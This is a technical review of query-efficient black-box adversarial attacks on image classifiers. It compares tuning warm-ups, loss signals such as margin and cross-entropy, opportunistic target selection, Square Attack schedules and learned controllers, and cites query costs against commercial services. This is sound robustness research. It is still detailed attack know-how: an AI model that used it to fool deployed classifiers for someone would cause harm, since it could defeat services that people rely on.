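Zhang and colleagues found that the best scale was 28 × 28 on all four datasets, after enlarging the smaller images to 224 × 224. To find it, the attacker has to test 7, 14, 28 and 56, which takes about 40,000 queries, plus those for binary searches. Zhang and colleagues mention only that the search takes less than ten minutes on one graphics card. Time is a fair measure when the attacker has a copy of the model, but at the $1.20 per 1,000 queries that Du and colleagues give as Clarifai's price, 40,000 queries would cost $48.

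The search would add 800 queries per attack if spread over the 50 image pairs in each of their tests. Spreading it over 200 images would reduce this to 200 queries each, as in Region Attack, and 2,000 images would reduce it to 20. A tester evaluating a model on a large set of images could easily spread the queries this way, but an attacker with one image could not.

Even without counting the search, PSBA did not always do much better than other attacks. With 1,000 queries per image on an ImageNet classifier, it succeeded on 20% of images, compared with 10% for HopSkipJump and 22% for two versions of QEBA, an older attack that also searches a smaller space. On a classifier of face photographs, PSBA succeeded on 86%, compared with 48% for the best version of QEBA. But PSBA also uses a trained image generator to produce its trial changes, so that gap can't be attributed to the choice of scale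 alone.

The best scale may differ between target models, which is a reason to test on the target itself. On a commercial face-comparison service, it was 56 × 56 instead of 28 × 28, and Zhang and colleagues found that different scales worked best for different model architectures. Benchmarks usually fix the settings, so their results don't show how much an attack could gain from a warm-up on each target model. For example, Zheng and colleagues use an initial block of 4 × 4 pixels for the attack of Moon and colleagues on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, although ImageNet pictures are much larger.

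### Choosing a size from queries the attack needs anyway

The warm-up in Region Attack needs many queries, partly because the attacker discards most of the results. If each of the four sizes gets 50 queries, 150 of the 200 go to sizes that the attacker rejects. Bayesian optimisation avoids this waste. The attack in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) chooses the resolution from scores it has already collected and repeats the choice every 40 queries, so an unreliable early choice can be replaced.

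With 1,000 queries per attack on CIFAR-10, choosing the resolution this way raised the success rate from 72% to 87%. On ImageNet, with 2,000 queries, it doubled the rate from 16% to 32%. Since W is effectively zero, any speed-up saves queries.

The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because the fixed resolution for CIFAR-10 was one recommended for another attack. In a smaller test on seven images of handwritten digits, changing the fixed resolution from 14 × 14 to 16 × 16 raised the success rate from 92% to 97%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from replacing a poor default, as in Region Attack.

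Ru and colleagues argue that the best resolution depends on the image. They attacked five CIFAR-10 images with nine target classes each, and the resolution with the highest success rate differed from image to image. Zhang and colleagues use one scale for every image in PSBA. Both findings can hold, because Zhang and colleagues looked for the scale that works best on average, which can be stable even if individual images differ. Also, with only nine attacks per image, chance alone could make the best resolution vary in Ru and colleagues' test.

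*SeRI* (Wang), a more recent label-only method, uses very short trials throughout the attack instead of a separate warm-up. The attacker makes the change in one region of the image stronger in one trial and weaker in another, then compares the distances to the decision boundary. The attacker then divides the region into smaller parts and repeats the test to decide where and how strongly to change the image.

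### Warm-ups that prepare a stand-in model

A warm-up can also train a stand-in for the target model, and queries to the stand-in don't count toward the attacker's query limit. Ma, Chen and Yong (2020) use a stand-in called the Simulator in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*. They train it beforehand on records of attacks against other networks, so that it can learn to imitate a new target from a few of the target's answers.

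The attack follows Bandits, with two queries per step. In the first ten steps, the attacker sends all 20 queries to the target model, updates the image as usual, and uses the outputs to adjust the Simulator. After that, the attacker queries the target model only every fifth step and the Simulator in between, and uses each new output from the target to adjust the Simulator further. All the warm-up queries help move the image towards a successful attack, unlike the rejected trials in Region Attack.

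These are the results for a limit of 10,000 queries, with PyramidNet-272 as the target on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNeXt-101 on TinyImageNet:

| Test | Bandits: success rate, average queries | Simulator Attack: success rate, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, L2 | 100%, 151 | 100%, 92 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted, L∞ | 99.6%, 1,015 | 96.5%, 779 |
| CIFAR-100, targeted, L2 | 99.6%, 1,442 | 97.8%, 829 |
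| TinyImageNet, targeted, L2 | 72.2%, 3,550 | 84.9%, 2,558 |

The Simulator saved queries in every row, but in two of them it also lowered the success rate, which can make the average query count look better. The TinyImageNet result is more convincing because the success rate also rose.

It is less clear how much of the saving comes from the Simulator's training. In the first test, Ma and colleagues replaced it with an untrained network that learned only from the target's answers during the attack. The average rose from 92 to 105 queries, compared with 151 for Bandits, so about three quarters of the saving remained without prior training. This may be because the attacker can move the image several times for each pair of real queries, even if the stand-in imitates the target poorly. An attack that made those extra moves without a stand-in would test this, but their comparison doesn't include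 one.

In untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, a longer warm-up raised the average number of queries. This makes sense for easy attacks, because the standard warm-up already accounts for 20 of the 48 queries that the L2 attack on the same classifier took on average. Harder attacks benefit from continuing to query the target model. In targeted L∞ attacks on CIFAR-100, querying it every third step instead of every fifth raised the success rate from 83.7% to 89.4%.

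*An Optimized Black-Box Adversarial Simulator Attack Based on Meta-Learning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simulator Attack+, which queries the target model often at first and less often later. At step s, the interval between steps that query the target is s/T + 1, up to a maximum, so a larger T makes it grow more slowly. If the interval is rounded down and T is 100, the first 100 steps all query the target model, giving a 200-query warm-up, ten times as long as the original's.

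The longer start made little difference by itself. Chen, Ding and colleagues tested nine combinations of T and the maximum interval in targeted attacks on one CIFAR-100 classifier. The averages ranged from 808 to 866 queries, and five of the nine combinations needed more than the original attack's 829.

Simulator Attack+ also has a warm start for targeted attacks. The attacker groups similar images and begins the attack on each image with a change that suits the centre of that image's group. If this doesn't work quickly, the attacker removes the change and starts again. In targeted L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, adding only this warm start reduced the average number of queries on PyramidNet-272 from 815 to 607.

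With all its additions, Simulator Attack+ averaged 570 queries in that test, but its success rate fell from 97.6% to 91.9%. Doubling the limit to 20,000 queries raised the success rate to 98.0% and the average to 765. At a similar success rate, the reduction in queries was therefore about 6%, and most of the apparent improvement came from failing on images that take many queries.

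## Which model outputs show that a setting is working?

Du and colleagues chose their tile size by the change in entropy. The probabilities from the same queries contain other signals that an attacker could use, but these signals can favor different settings.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and class 1 is correct. An attacker tries two settings for a few steps each. Setting A changes the probabilities to (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and setting B to (0.52, 0.46, 0.02).

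| Signal | Start | After A | After B | Better setting by this signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in nats | 0.39 | 1.04 | 0.78 | A |
| Probability of the true class | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 | A |
| Margin in probabilities | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.06 | B |
| Probability of class 2, if it is the target | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.46 | B |
| Probability of class 3, if it is the target | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 | A |
| Top label | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 1 | Neither |

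Entropy here is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For setting A, it is 0.5 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.25 × 1.39 = 1.04 nats.

In an untargeted attack, B is closer to success. Moving slightly more than 0.03 of probability from class 1 to class 2 would change its label, while A would need a shift of more than 0.125 to a single rival class. But the margin measures closeness in the model's scores, not in the image, so B could still take longer if further changes to the image stop raising class 2's probability.

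### What each signal can miss

| Signal | What the attacker has to see | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Probabilities of all classes | Which class is gaining |
| True-class probability | The true class's score | Whether any one rival is close |
| Target-class probability | The target's score, which a short list may leave out | Whether another class is still ahead |
| Margin | The top two scores, until the attack succeeds | Gains by classes other than the strongest rival |
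| Ranking | Labels in order, without scores | Any change that doesn't alter the order |

Entropy is the least direct of these signals. An attack that ends at (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) has succeeded, but the entropy is 0.39, the same as for the original photograph. An attacker who always tries to raise entropy would reject the last steps of this attack.

The true class is certainly the model's top prediction when its probability is above 0.5, but it can also be the top prediction at much lower probabilities. With 1,000 classes, it would still rank first at 0.002 if the others shared the rest evenly. Similarly, a targeted attack has certainly succeeded once the target class's probability exceeds 0.5, but it may have succeeded before then.

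A ranking changes only when two classes swap places, so most small changes to an image leave the ranking unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues get a finer signal by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging the target's score across them. If the model returns the top k labels in order, a target in position r scores k − r points. If the target is third out of five labels in half of the copies and fourth in the other half, the average is 1.5. Each average takes many queries, which helps explain why their label-only attack needed millions.

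### Margin or cross-entropy?

Score-based attacks usually minimize either the margin or a cross-entropy-based loss. In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy version minimizes the logarithm of the true class's probability. Random search only checks whether the score has fallen, so it makes the same decisions with this logarithm as with the probability itself.

The difference between the two signals follows from the softmax formula. Let y be the true class, z the logits and p the probabilities. For a small change to the image,

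Δ log p_y ≈ (1 − p_y) · (Δz_y − Σ_{k≠y} w_k · Δz_k), where w_k = p_k / (1 − p_y)

Cross-entropy therefore compares the true class with a weighted average of all its rivals, while the margin compares it with only the strongest rival. After setting A, classes 2 and 3 each have a weight of 0.5. Slightly raising one of their logits and lowering the other by the same amount would barely change the cross-entropy, even though it brings the image closer to misclassification. After setting B, class 2 has a weight of 0.96, so the two signals nearly agree.

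In a targeted attack, the average becomes an advantage because the target has to overtake every other class. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack used queries less efficiently in targeted attacks when it used the margin, which compares the target only with its strongest competitor. They suspect that the strongest competitor kept changing, so successive changes to the image partly cancelled out, especially with ImageNet's many classes. With the target's cross-entropy instead, they reached the target on all 1,000 images in an average of 4,584 queries, but they give no figures for the margin version. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also uses the margin for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones.

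An attacker can compute the margin from probabilities or from their logarithms. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* uses logarithms because one class tends to dominate the probabilities, which makes the raw values less informative. The difference log p_y − log p_k also equals the difference between the two logits, so the attacker doesn't need access to the logits.

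The two versions of the margin can rank the same outputs differently. If the true class had a probability of 0.30 and seven others had 0.10 each, the margin in probabilities would be 0.20, smaller than the 0.25 after setting A. But the true class would be three times as probable as any rival, compared with twice after A. Spreading probability over many classes shrinks the margin in probabilities even if no rival becomes more probable relative to the true class.

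### Opportunistic Target Selection

If an attacker only lowers the true class's probability, the lost probability can go to any other class. One change might raise "lynx" and the next might raise "sofa" at the expense of "lynx", so the image can move toward several wrong classes without being classified as any of them. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) calls this class drift.

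The proposed remedy, OTS, starts as an untargeted attack. After a few steps, the attacker picks the wrong class with the highest probability as a fixed target and tries to raise that class's probability for the rest of the attack. The attack still succeeds if the model predicts a different wrong class.

Tariolle and Yger tested OTS with SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on five ImageNet models. They ran three versions of each attack on 100 images per model, for a total of 4,500 runs. The first version was untargeted, and the second used OTS. The third targeted from the start the class that an untargeted run with the same random numbers had reached. A real attacker couldn't know that class in advance, so this version indicates how much a good target could help.

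The L∞ bound was 8/255. SimBA and Square Attack could run for up to 10,000 iterations and Bandits for up to 5,000. One iteration took one query in Square Attack and about 1.5 in SimBA. Square Attack normally uses the margin, but Tariolle and Yger gave it cross-entropy so that class drift could occur. The attacker picked a target once the same wrong class had stayed in the lead for 10 accepted changes in SimBA or 8 in Square Attack. The median switch to a target came after about 12 iterations in SimBA and 141 in Square Attack.

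| Model | SimBA: untargeted, OTS | Square Attack with cross-entropy: untargeted, OTS | Bandits: untargeted, OTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77%, 78% | 100%, 100% | 47%, 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85%, 90% | 100%, 100% | 37%, 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84%, 85% | 100%, 100% | 49%, 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43%, 70% | 81%, 94% | 25%, 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46%, 52% | 100%, 100% | 28%, 24% |

The improvement on ResNet-50 is large, and OTS did almost as well there as the version with the known target, which reached 70% with SimBA and 95% with Square Attack. The benefit persisted when Tariolle and Yger repeated the ResNet-50 test with five sets of random numbers. On the other models, SimBA gained 1 to 6 percentage points, or only one to six images per model, and Square Attack could not improve because it already had no failures.

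With each failure counted as 10,000 iterations, OTS cut Square Attack's average over the five models from 1,076 iterations to 759. It cut SimBA's average by only about 5%, from 5,426 to 5,164.

### Why picking a target helps

The choice of target matters far more than when the attacker chooses it. When Tariolle and Yger aimed at a random wrong class on ResNet-50, the success rate fell well below that of the untargeted versions, to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack. But the timing of the switch made no significant difference between iterations 5 and 500, so the attacker doesn't need to tune this setting when using OTS.

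The attacker may not need the untargeted steps, because one query on the original image is enough to choose a good target with either SimBA or Square Attack. Targeting the original image's runner-up class from the start gave a success rate of 79% with SimBA, compared with 80% for OTS in the same test, and 96% with Square Attack, the same as OTS. Five untargeted steps raised Square Attack's rate to 99%, but that difference of three images in 100 could be chance. SimBA's changes are so small that OTS always chose the original runner-up. With Square Attack, OTS chose it in 64% of runs, because large squares disturb the ranking more.

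Tariolle and Yger also tracked how closely SimBA's changes to the image aligned with those made by an attack on the known target. After 500 iterations, the cosine between the two was 0.17 for the untargeted attack and 0.87 with OTS. This fits their account of class drift, but two attacks that aim at the same class will change the image in similar ways, so the 0.87 partly reflects the shared target class.

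The comparison with the margin is more informative. It used Square Attack on ResNet-50 with up to 15,000 iterations.

| Square Attack version | Success rate | Median iterations when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, untargeted | 85.0% | 335 |
| Cross-entropy with OTS | 98.0% | 756 |
| Cross-entropy, known target | 99.0% | 640 |
| Margin, untargeted | 98.7% | 366 |
| Margin with OTS | 98.7% | 396 |

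OTS adds nothing when the attacker uses the margin loss, because the attacker already follows the strongest competing class at every step. OTS does help with cross-entropy, closing nearly all of the gap to the margin loss. The margin results may come from a smaller set of images than the others, since a success rate of 98.7% isn't possible with 100 images but would fit 74 out of 75.

The medians are less encouraging for an attacker with few queries. The untargeted cross-entropy attack had succeeded on about 42% of all images by iteration 335. OTS took until iteration 756 to reach about 49%, while the margin version reached it by iteration 366. Tariolle and Yger attribute the higher median to hard images that only OTS solved, which take many iterations. That is plausible, but it also means much of the benefit may come after the first 1,000 queries. These runs can't show whether it does, because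 Square Attack's schedule depends on the total budget and would shrink the squares sooner in a shorter attack.

Square Attack also needed more queries here than in its original tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported a median of 213 queries for the margin version on a ResNet-50 with a bound of only 4/255. A difference in the network's training or the attack's code could explain the higher count.

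Tariolle and Yger argue that OTS is useful for attacks that can't use the margin, because the margin requires logits at every step. But any attacker who sees the probabilities can compute the margin from their logarithms. SimBA could accept a change whenever the margin falls, without any other modification. Tariolle and Yger compare OTS with the margin only on Square Attack, so it is unclear whether OTS would still help if SimBA used the margin.

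### Where it made no difference

OTS did not improve Bandits, whose success rate on VGG-16 fell from 49% to 41%. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to Bandits' running gradient estimate, which already keeps the attack moving in a consistent direction. They didn't test this explanation separately.

OTS also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained models, with 50 images each. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, depending on the model and version. For most images on the robust ResNet-50, Square Attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed, with 22 failures in the untargeted version and 21 in each of the others. It succeeded after more than 100 iterations on only 9 or 10 images, where a better direction could have saved queries. With so few of these images, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

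No published study appears to compare entropy, true-class probability, target-class probability, margin and ranking within the same attack. The tests of OTS come closest, but they compare signals for guiding each step, not for choosing a setting such as the tile size. Du and colleagues compared their entropy rule only with fixed sizes. A direct test would take little effort, because a researcher could record all the probabilities from one set of warm-ups, compute every signal from them, and check which best predicts how many queries the full attack needs.

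### When the model returns only some scores

If a service shows only its top score, the attacker would see 0.50 after setting A and 0.52 after setting B, and would probably choose A. The top two scores are enough to compute the margin, because until the attack succeeds they belong to the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Computing entropy requires the scores of all classes. If the top five of 1,000 scores add up to 0.9, the other 995 could add anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.92 nats to the entropy, a much wider range than the difference of 0.26 nats between A and B.

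When a model returns scores for only its top few labels, the target class's score may be missing. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this by starting from an image of the target class and moving towards the original only as far as the target stays on the list. With just the top label and its score, their attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, more than four times the median with all the probabilities available.

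In 2018, Du and colleagues used an early method similar to OTS, choosing their targets from the model's list of top classes. Against Baidu's animal identifier, they first lowered the score for "non-animal" until it dropped out of the top five, then picked a target from the classes that remained. They chose purple heron, which had the lowest score of the five. They also had to take smaller steps whenever the target was about to drop off the list. On InceptionV3 with the top 20 scores visible, moving "whistle" from fifth place to first took 10,820 queries. Given how much the choice of target mattered for OTS, starting with the highest-scoring wrong class might have saved queries, but they didn't compare the two choices.

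Attackers don't always make good use of a partial list of scores. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks that see only the top label and its score. With up to 100,000 queries, it did much better than the corresponding attack of Ilyas and colleagues, but mostly worse than SignFlip, which uses only the label. They conclude that attacks for this kind of access are still underdeveloped, since extra information should never make an attacker worse off.

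### When the scores are miscalibrated

A model is miscalibrated if its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the confidence but never the order of the classes. It can still change which setting looks better when settings are compared by the true class's probability. Doubling the logits in the first example would change the probabilities to (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) after A and (0.56, 0.44, 0.001) after B. The true class's probability would now be lower after B, although the images and predicted labels would be the same. The logit margin would double from 0.69 to 1.39 after A and from 0.12 to 0.25 after B, so B would still have the smaller margin and remain the better choice.

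When the model rounds its scores, extreme confidence can completely hide an attack's progress. With two classes, reducing the logit margin from 3.5 to 3.0 lowers the true class's probability from 0.971 to 0.953. If the logits were five times as large, both would round to 1.0000, and taking logarithms wouldn't recover the difference.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, scaled the logits of a model that labels film reviews. This raised its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% and left its accuracy on ordinary reviews at 89.0%. It also raised the model's accuracy under a word-replacement attack from 20.4% to 59.3%. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared when they recalibrated the model before the attack. The experiment used text, but image classifiers use the same softmax function, so a tester should check for extreme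 confidence before concluding that a setting has failed.

Recalibration works because the scale is the same for every query. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes a defense that multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query. If the true logit margin falls from 2.0 to 1.5 but the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 3, the attacker sees the margin rise from 1.0 to 4.5 and rejects a useful change. With multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 48.5%. The order of the classes stays correct, so an attacker could still use it to choose a target for OTS, but the target's probability would no longer reliably guide the steps that follow.

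## How should settings change while the attack runs?

A setting that works best for the first query often works poorly for the thousandth. HopSkipJump shortens its steps according to a formula, and Boundary Attack adjusts them based on how often they succeed. Square Attack is easier to study because each trial takes one query and the size of the square is the only setting that changes during the attack.

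### Why large changes help early and small ones late

In each trial of the L∞ version of Square Attack, the attacker paints a square at a random position, replacing any earlier change there, and keeps it if the margin falls. The square shifts each of the three colour channels up or down by ε, which gives eight possible combinations. Because every pixel in the square moves all the way to the limit, the attacker can make a smaller change only by using a smaller square. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare shrinking the square to reducing the step size in gradient methods.

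Large squares work early in the attack, when they cover random stripes and little progress can be lost. Later they stop working because they mostly cover changes that the attacker kept for lowering the margin.

A simplified model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the change to the image consists of many separate blocks, each raising or lowering the margin by the same amount. The attacker reverses either one or nine random blocks and keeps the result if the margin falls. The gain is the average net number of blocks corrected per query.

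| Blocks that raise the margin | One block: trials kept, gain | Nine blocks: trials kept, gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50%, 0.50 | 50%, 1.23 |
| 40% | 40%, 0.40 | 27%, 0.52 |
| 30% | 30%, 0.30 | 10%, 0.16 |
| 20% | 20%, 0.20 | 2%, 0.03 |

When half the blocks are wrong, reversing nine at a time is about 2.5 times as fast as reversing one at a time. When only 20% are wrong, reversing one at a time is more than seven times as fast as reversing nine. Real pixels have unequal and overlapping effects, so a real attacker can't use these figures to decide when to switch.

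Andriushchenko and colleagues' convergence proof points the same way. For random search on a smooth function, they show that one query with step size γ lowers the loss on average by at least

aGγ − bγ²

where G is the length of the gradient and a and b are constants. This guarantee is largest at γ = aG/(2b), so the best step shrinks as the gradient does. Their theorem, however, uses a single step size for the whole attack, proportional to 1/√T for T steps, so the attacker has to know the budget in advance even in theory.

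The proof covers a variant that picks the direction of change separately for every pixel in the square. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, this variant needed 153 queries on average, while the actual attack, which uses one colour per square, needed 73. The shape matters even more, since scattering the same number of pixels at random raised the average to 339. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the small square filters in convolutional networks, because a square covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area.

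### A schedule tied to the budget

The setting p is the share of the image that a square covers. The attacker chooses its starting value, then halves it after 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the query budget. On an image w pixels wide, the square's width is w√p, rounded to a whole number. For a 32 × 32 image and a starting p of 0.3, the schedule is:

| Share p | Width before rounding | Used until query, budget of 500 | Used until query, budget of 5,000 |
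|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17.5 | Under 1 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 12.4 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.075 | 8.8 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0375 | 6.2 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.0188 | 4.4 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.0094 | 3.1 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.0047 | 2.2 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.0023 | 1.5 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.0012 | 1.1 | 500 | 5,000 |

With a budget of 500 queries, query 350 is 70% of the way through the attack. The square's area has been halved seven times by then, so the square is about 1.5 pixels wide. With a budget of 5,000, the area has been halved only three times by query 350, and the square is about 6 pixels wide. Rounding the widths to whole pixels gives areas of 4 and 36 pixels.

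Software can differ from the published schedule. For example, torchattacks, a library of adversarial attacks, has a ninth halving at 5% of the budget. With that code, the squares at query 350 would be 1 and 4 pixels wide.

An attacker who doesn't know the query budget may shrink the squares too slowly or too quickly. If they plan for 5,000 queries and the service blocks them after 500, they will never have tried a square smaller than 6 pixels. If they plan for 500 but could have continued, they will have been changing single pixels since query 400. One in eight single-pixel squares also wastes a query because it has the colour that is already there.

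For the same reason, the success rate after 500 queries of a 10,000-query attack doesn't predict the result of an attack planned for 500.

For easy targets, the schedule hardly matters. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, the median attack took 11 of a possible 10,000 queries, so half the attacks ended by about the first halving. They also tried ten starting values of p from 0.0125 to 0.4 on the same model, and each succeeded on every image with an average below 140 queries. But in other experiments they used values from 0.01, for targeted attacks on ImageNet, to 0.8, for well-defended models of handwritten digits, so one value may not suit every task.

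### AutoAttack's version

Croce and Hein include Square Attack in AutoAttack, their set of attacks that needs no manual tuning. They start at p = 0.8 and allow 5,000 queries, but halve p at the query counts meant for a budget of 10,000. On a 32 × 32 image, the first square is 29 pixels wide and the last about 4. Because the halving points don't scale with the budget, the square is 10 pixels wide at query 350 whatever the budget is.

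The defaults in torchattacks are also p = 0.8 and 5,000 queries, but the library rescales the schedule to the budget. By query 4,500, its squares are 1 pixel wide, whereas they would be 3 pixels wide without rescaling. Two testers who report the same attack, starting value and budget may therefore have run different schedules.

*Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) compared the original schedule with AutoAttack's on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. With 500 queries, AutoAttack's schedule reduced robust accuracy more on all 16, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The two schedules were almost equal at 1,000 queries, and at 5,000 the original reduced robust accuracy more on every model, by an average of 1.7 points.

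This suggests that the original schedule shrinks the squares too quickly in short attacks. Within 500 queries, AutoAttack's squares never get smaller than 10 pixels, while the original's shrink to a single pixel. The starting values also differ (0.8 and 0.3), so the comparison doesn't isolate the rate of shrinking. An attacker who doesn't know the budget could safely use AutoAttack's schedule, since on these models it did less than 2 points worse on average at every tested budget.

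### A controller that decides when to shrink

Yatsura and colleagues' own attack, Meta Square Attack, replaces the schedule with a small neural network called a controller. It receives two numbers before each trial. One is the elapsed time, log₂(t/5,000 + 1), where t is the number of queries so far. The other is a running acceptance rate:

R_t = γR_{t−1} + (1 − γ) · r_t / 0.25

Here r_t is 1 if the attacker kept the latest square and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how slowly old results lose weight. R starts at 1 and stays near 1 if the attacker keeps a quarter of the squares. With γ = 0.9, keeping a square raises R from 1 to 1.3, and rejecting one lowers R from 1 to 0.9.

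The controller has two hidden layers of ten units each, or about 150 adjustable numbers. It outputs a position between the smallest and largest possible widths, so the same controller works on images of any size. The time scale of 5,000 stays the same in every test, so the attacker doesn't have to know the actual budget. A second small network chooses the square's colour, using a separate acceptance rate for each of the eight colours.

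Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on one source model, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They ran ten rounds of training, each attacking 1,000 images with 1,000 queries per image, for a total of about 10 million queries to the source model. The training loss was close to its lowest value after two rounds. Training requires the source model's gradients, but the trained controller needs only scores from the target model.

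They rewarded the controller for the immediate increase in the model's loss after each square, because tracing how a choice affects hundreds of later steps would have made the training signal extremely noisy. The drawback is that the controller gets no credit for a choice that helps only later. They also had to allow fractional square widths during training, by partly colouring the border pixels, because a whole-number width has no useful gradient.

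To see what the controller had learned, Yatsura and colleagues fed it constant, artificial acceptance rates. It always reduced the square's width over time, but more slowly when the rate was high. The slower reduction makes sense because frequent successes with large squares mean that the broad pattern of the change can still improve. In another artificial test, squares up to a hidden target width succeeded 40% of the time and larger ones 10%. The controller's widths followed the target fairly well, even when the target changed in ways unlike anything in training.

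### How much the controller helped

The table gives the average robust accuracy of the 16 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. The last column compares Meta Square Attack with whichever fixed schedule did better on each model.

| Query budget | Original schedule | AutoAttack's schedule | Meta Square Attack | Average improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.0% | 72.9% | 68.6% | 4.29 |
| 1,000 | 68.6% | 68.7% | 64.6% | 3.87 |
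| 2,500 | 61.9% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 1.63 |
| 5,000 | 58.6% | 60.3% | 58.2% | 0.38 |

With 500 queries, Meta Square Attack did as well as the fixed schedules with 1,000. The improvement at 500 queries ranged from 3.1 to 5.6 points across models, so it did not depend on a few unusual ones. At 5,000 queries, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.0.

The improvement of 4.29 points amounts to about a third more successes. The models classify only about 86% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack's schedule fooled them on about 13% of all images within 500 queries, and Meta Square Attack on about 17.5%. The comparison is also demanding, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which fixed schedule would do better.

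The advantage may fade at larger budgets because training stopped at 1,000 queries and the controller has to extrapolate beyond that. The original schedule also works best in long attacks, which leaves less room for improvement there. Even the best result leaves accuracy well above the average of about 52% that these models keep under the full AutoAttack, which mostly uses their gradients.

### Size, colour and feedback

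Yatsura and colleagues tested the size and colour controllers separately. These are the robust accuracies on one of the 16 models:

| Square size | Colour | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | Random | 80.6% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Original schedule | Learned | 81.0% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 67.2% |
| AutoAttack's schedule | Random | 80.0% | 76.8% | 72.2% | 69.2% |
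| Learned | Random | 76.9% | 73.7% | 69.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

In short attacks, the whole improvement comes from the size controller, but at 5,000 queries, the original schedule with learned colours did as well as the full method. The same pattern holds on average over all 16 models. The size controller alone reached 68.7% at 500 queries, but at 5,000 it did no better than the original schedule, with 58.7%.

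The colour controller needs more queries to learn which colours work on a particular image because it tracks eight acceptance rates instead of one. This may explain why it helps mainly in longer attacks. On one model, it chose black and white squares about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

These tests do not include a size controller whose only input is the elapsed time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from adapting to each image. A better fixed schedule might achieve most of it, and an attacker could copy that schedule into a table and use it without a neural network.

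### Transfer beyond CIFAR-10

The same controller also worked on ImageNet, although the images are much larger and the controller wasn't trained on any of them. On a defended ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255, replacing AutoAttack's schedule with the controller lowered robust accuracy from 54.6% to 52.5% at 500 queries and from 48.1% to 45.8% at 5,000. These gains are less certain than those on CIFAR-10 because the averages cover only three runs and have standard errors of about 1 point.

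In targeted attacks on undefended ImageNet models, the difference was much larger. Within 1,000 queries, the original schedule reached the target class on about 3% of the images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, while Meta Square Attack reached it on about 33%. But the original schedule started from p = 0.01, a value that Andriushchenko and colleagues had used with a limit of 100,000 queries. On a 224 × 224 image, this makes the first square 22 pixels wide, and rescaling the schedule to a budget of 1,000 queries shrinks the square to 6 pixels after 100 queries. The comparison did not include AutoAttack's schedule, so much of the gap may come from a poor baseline.

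The controller didn't always help. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 5,000 queries, robust accuracy was 1.3% with the controller and 1.0% with the original schedule.

For L2 attacks, Yatsura and colleagues trained a separate size controller. In these attacks, the attacker moves some of the change from one window of the image to another, which keeps the total distance at ε. On one CIFAR-10 model, the improvement over AutoAttack's schedule grew from 0.5 points at 500 queries to 1.8 at 5,000, whereas in L∞ attacks the improvement shrank with more queries.

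### The one-fifth rule

Evolution strategies, which improve a solution by making random changes and keeping the best, have long used a much simpler feedback rule. In an attack, this would mean making larger changes if more than a fifth of recent trials succeeded, and smaller ones if fewer did. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) traces this one-fifth rule to three independent discoveries between 1968 and 1973.

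The reasoning resembles the block example. On a smooth function, a tiny random step succeeds about half the time but gains almost nothing, and a huge one almost always fails. The best step size is in between and has a typical success rate. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) describes a success rate of one fifth as a compromise between the best rates on two standard test functions.

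One version of the rule checks the success rate after every ten trials. It multiplies the step size by 0.85 if the rate is below one fifth and divides it by 0.85 if the rate is above. *Modellierung und Simulation der Dynamik von Fussgängerströmen* (2026), a work on pedestrian flows that uses the rule, credits these values to Schwefel in 1977. Ten trials give a very rough estimate of the success rate, so even if the true rate is exactly one fifth, the rule changes the step size about 70% of the time. Each change is small, so many of these errors cancel out.

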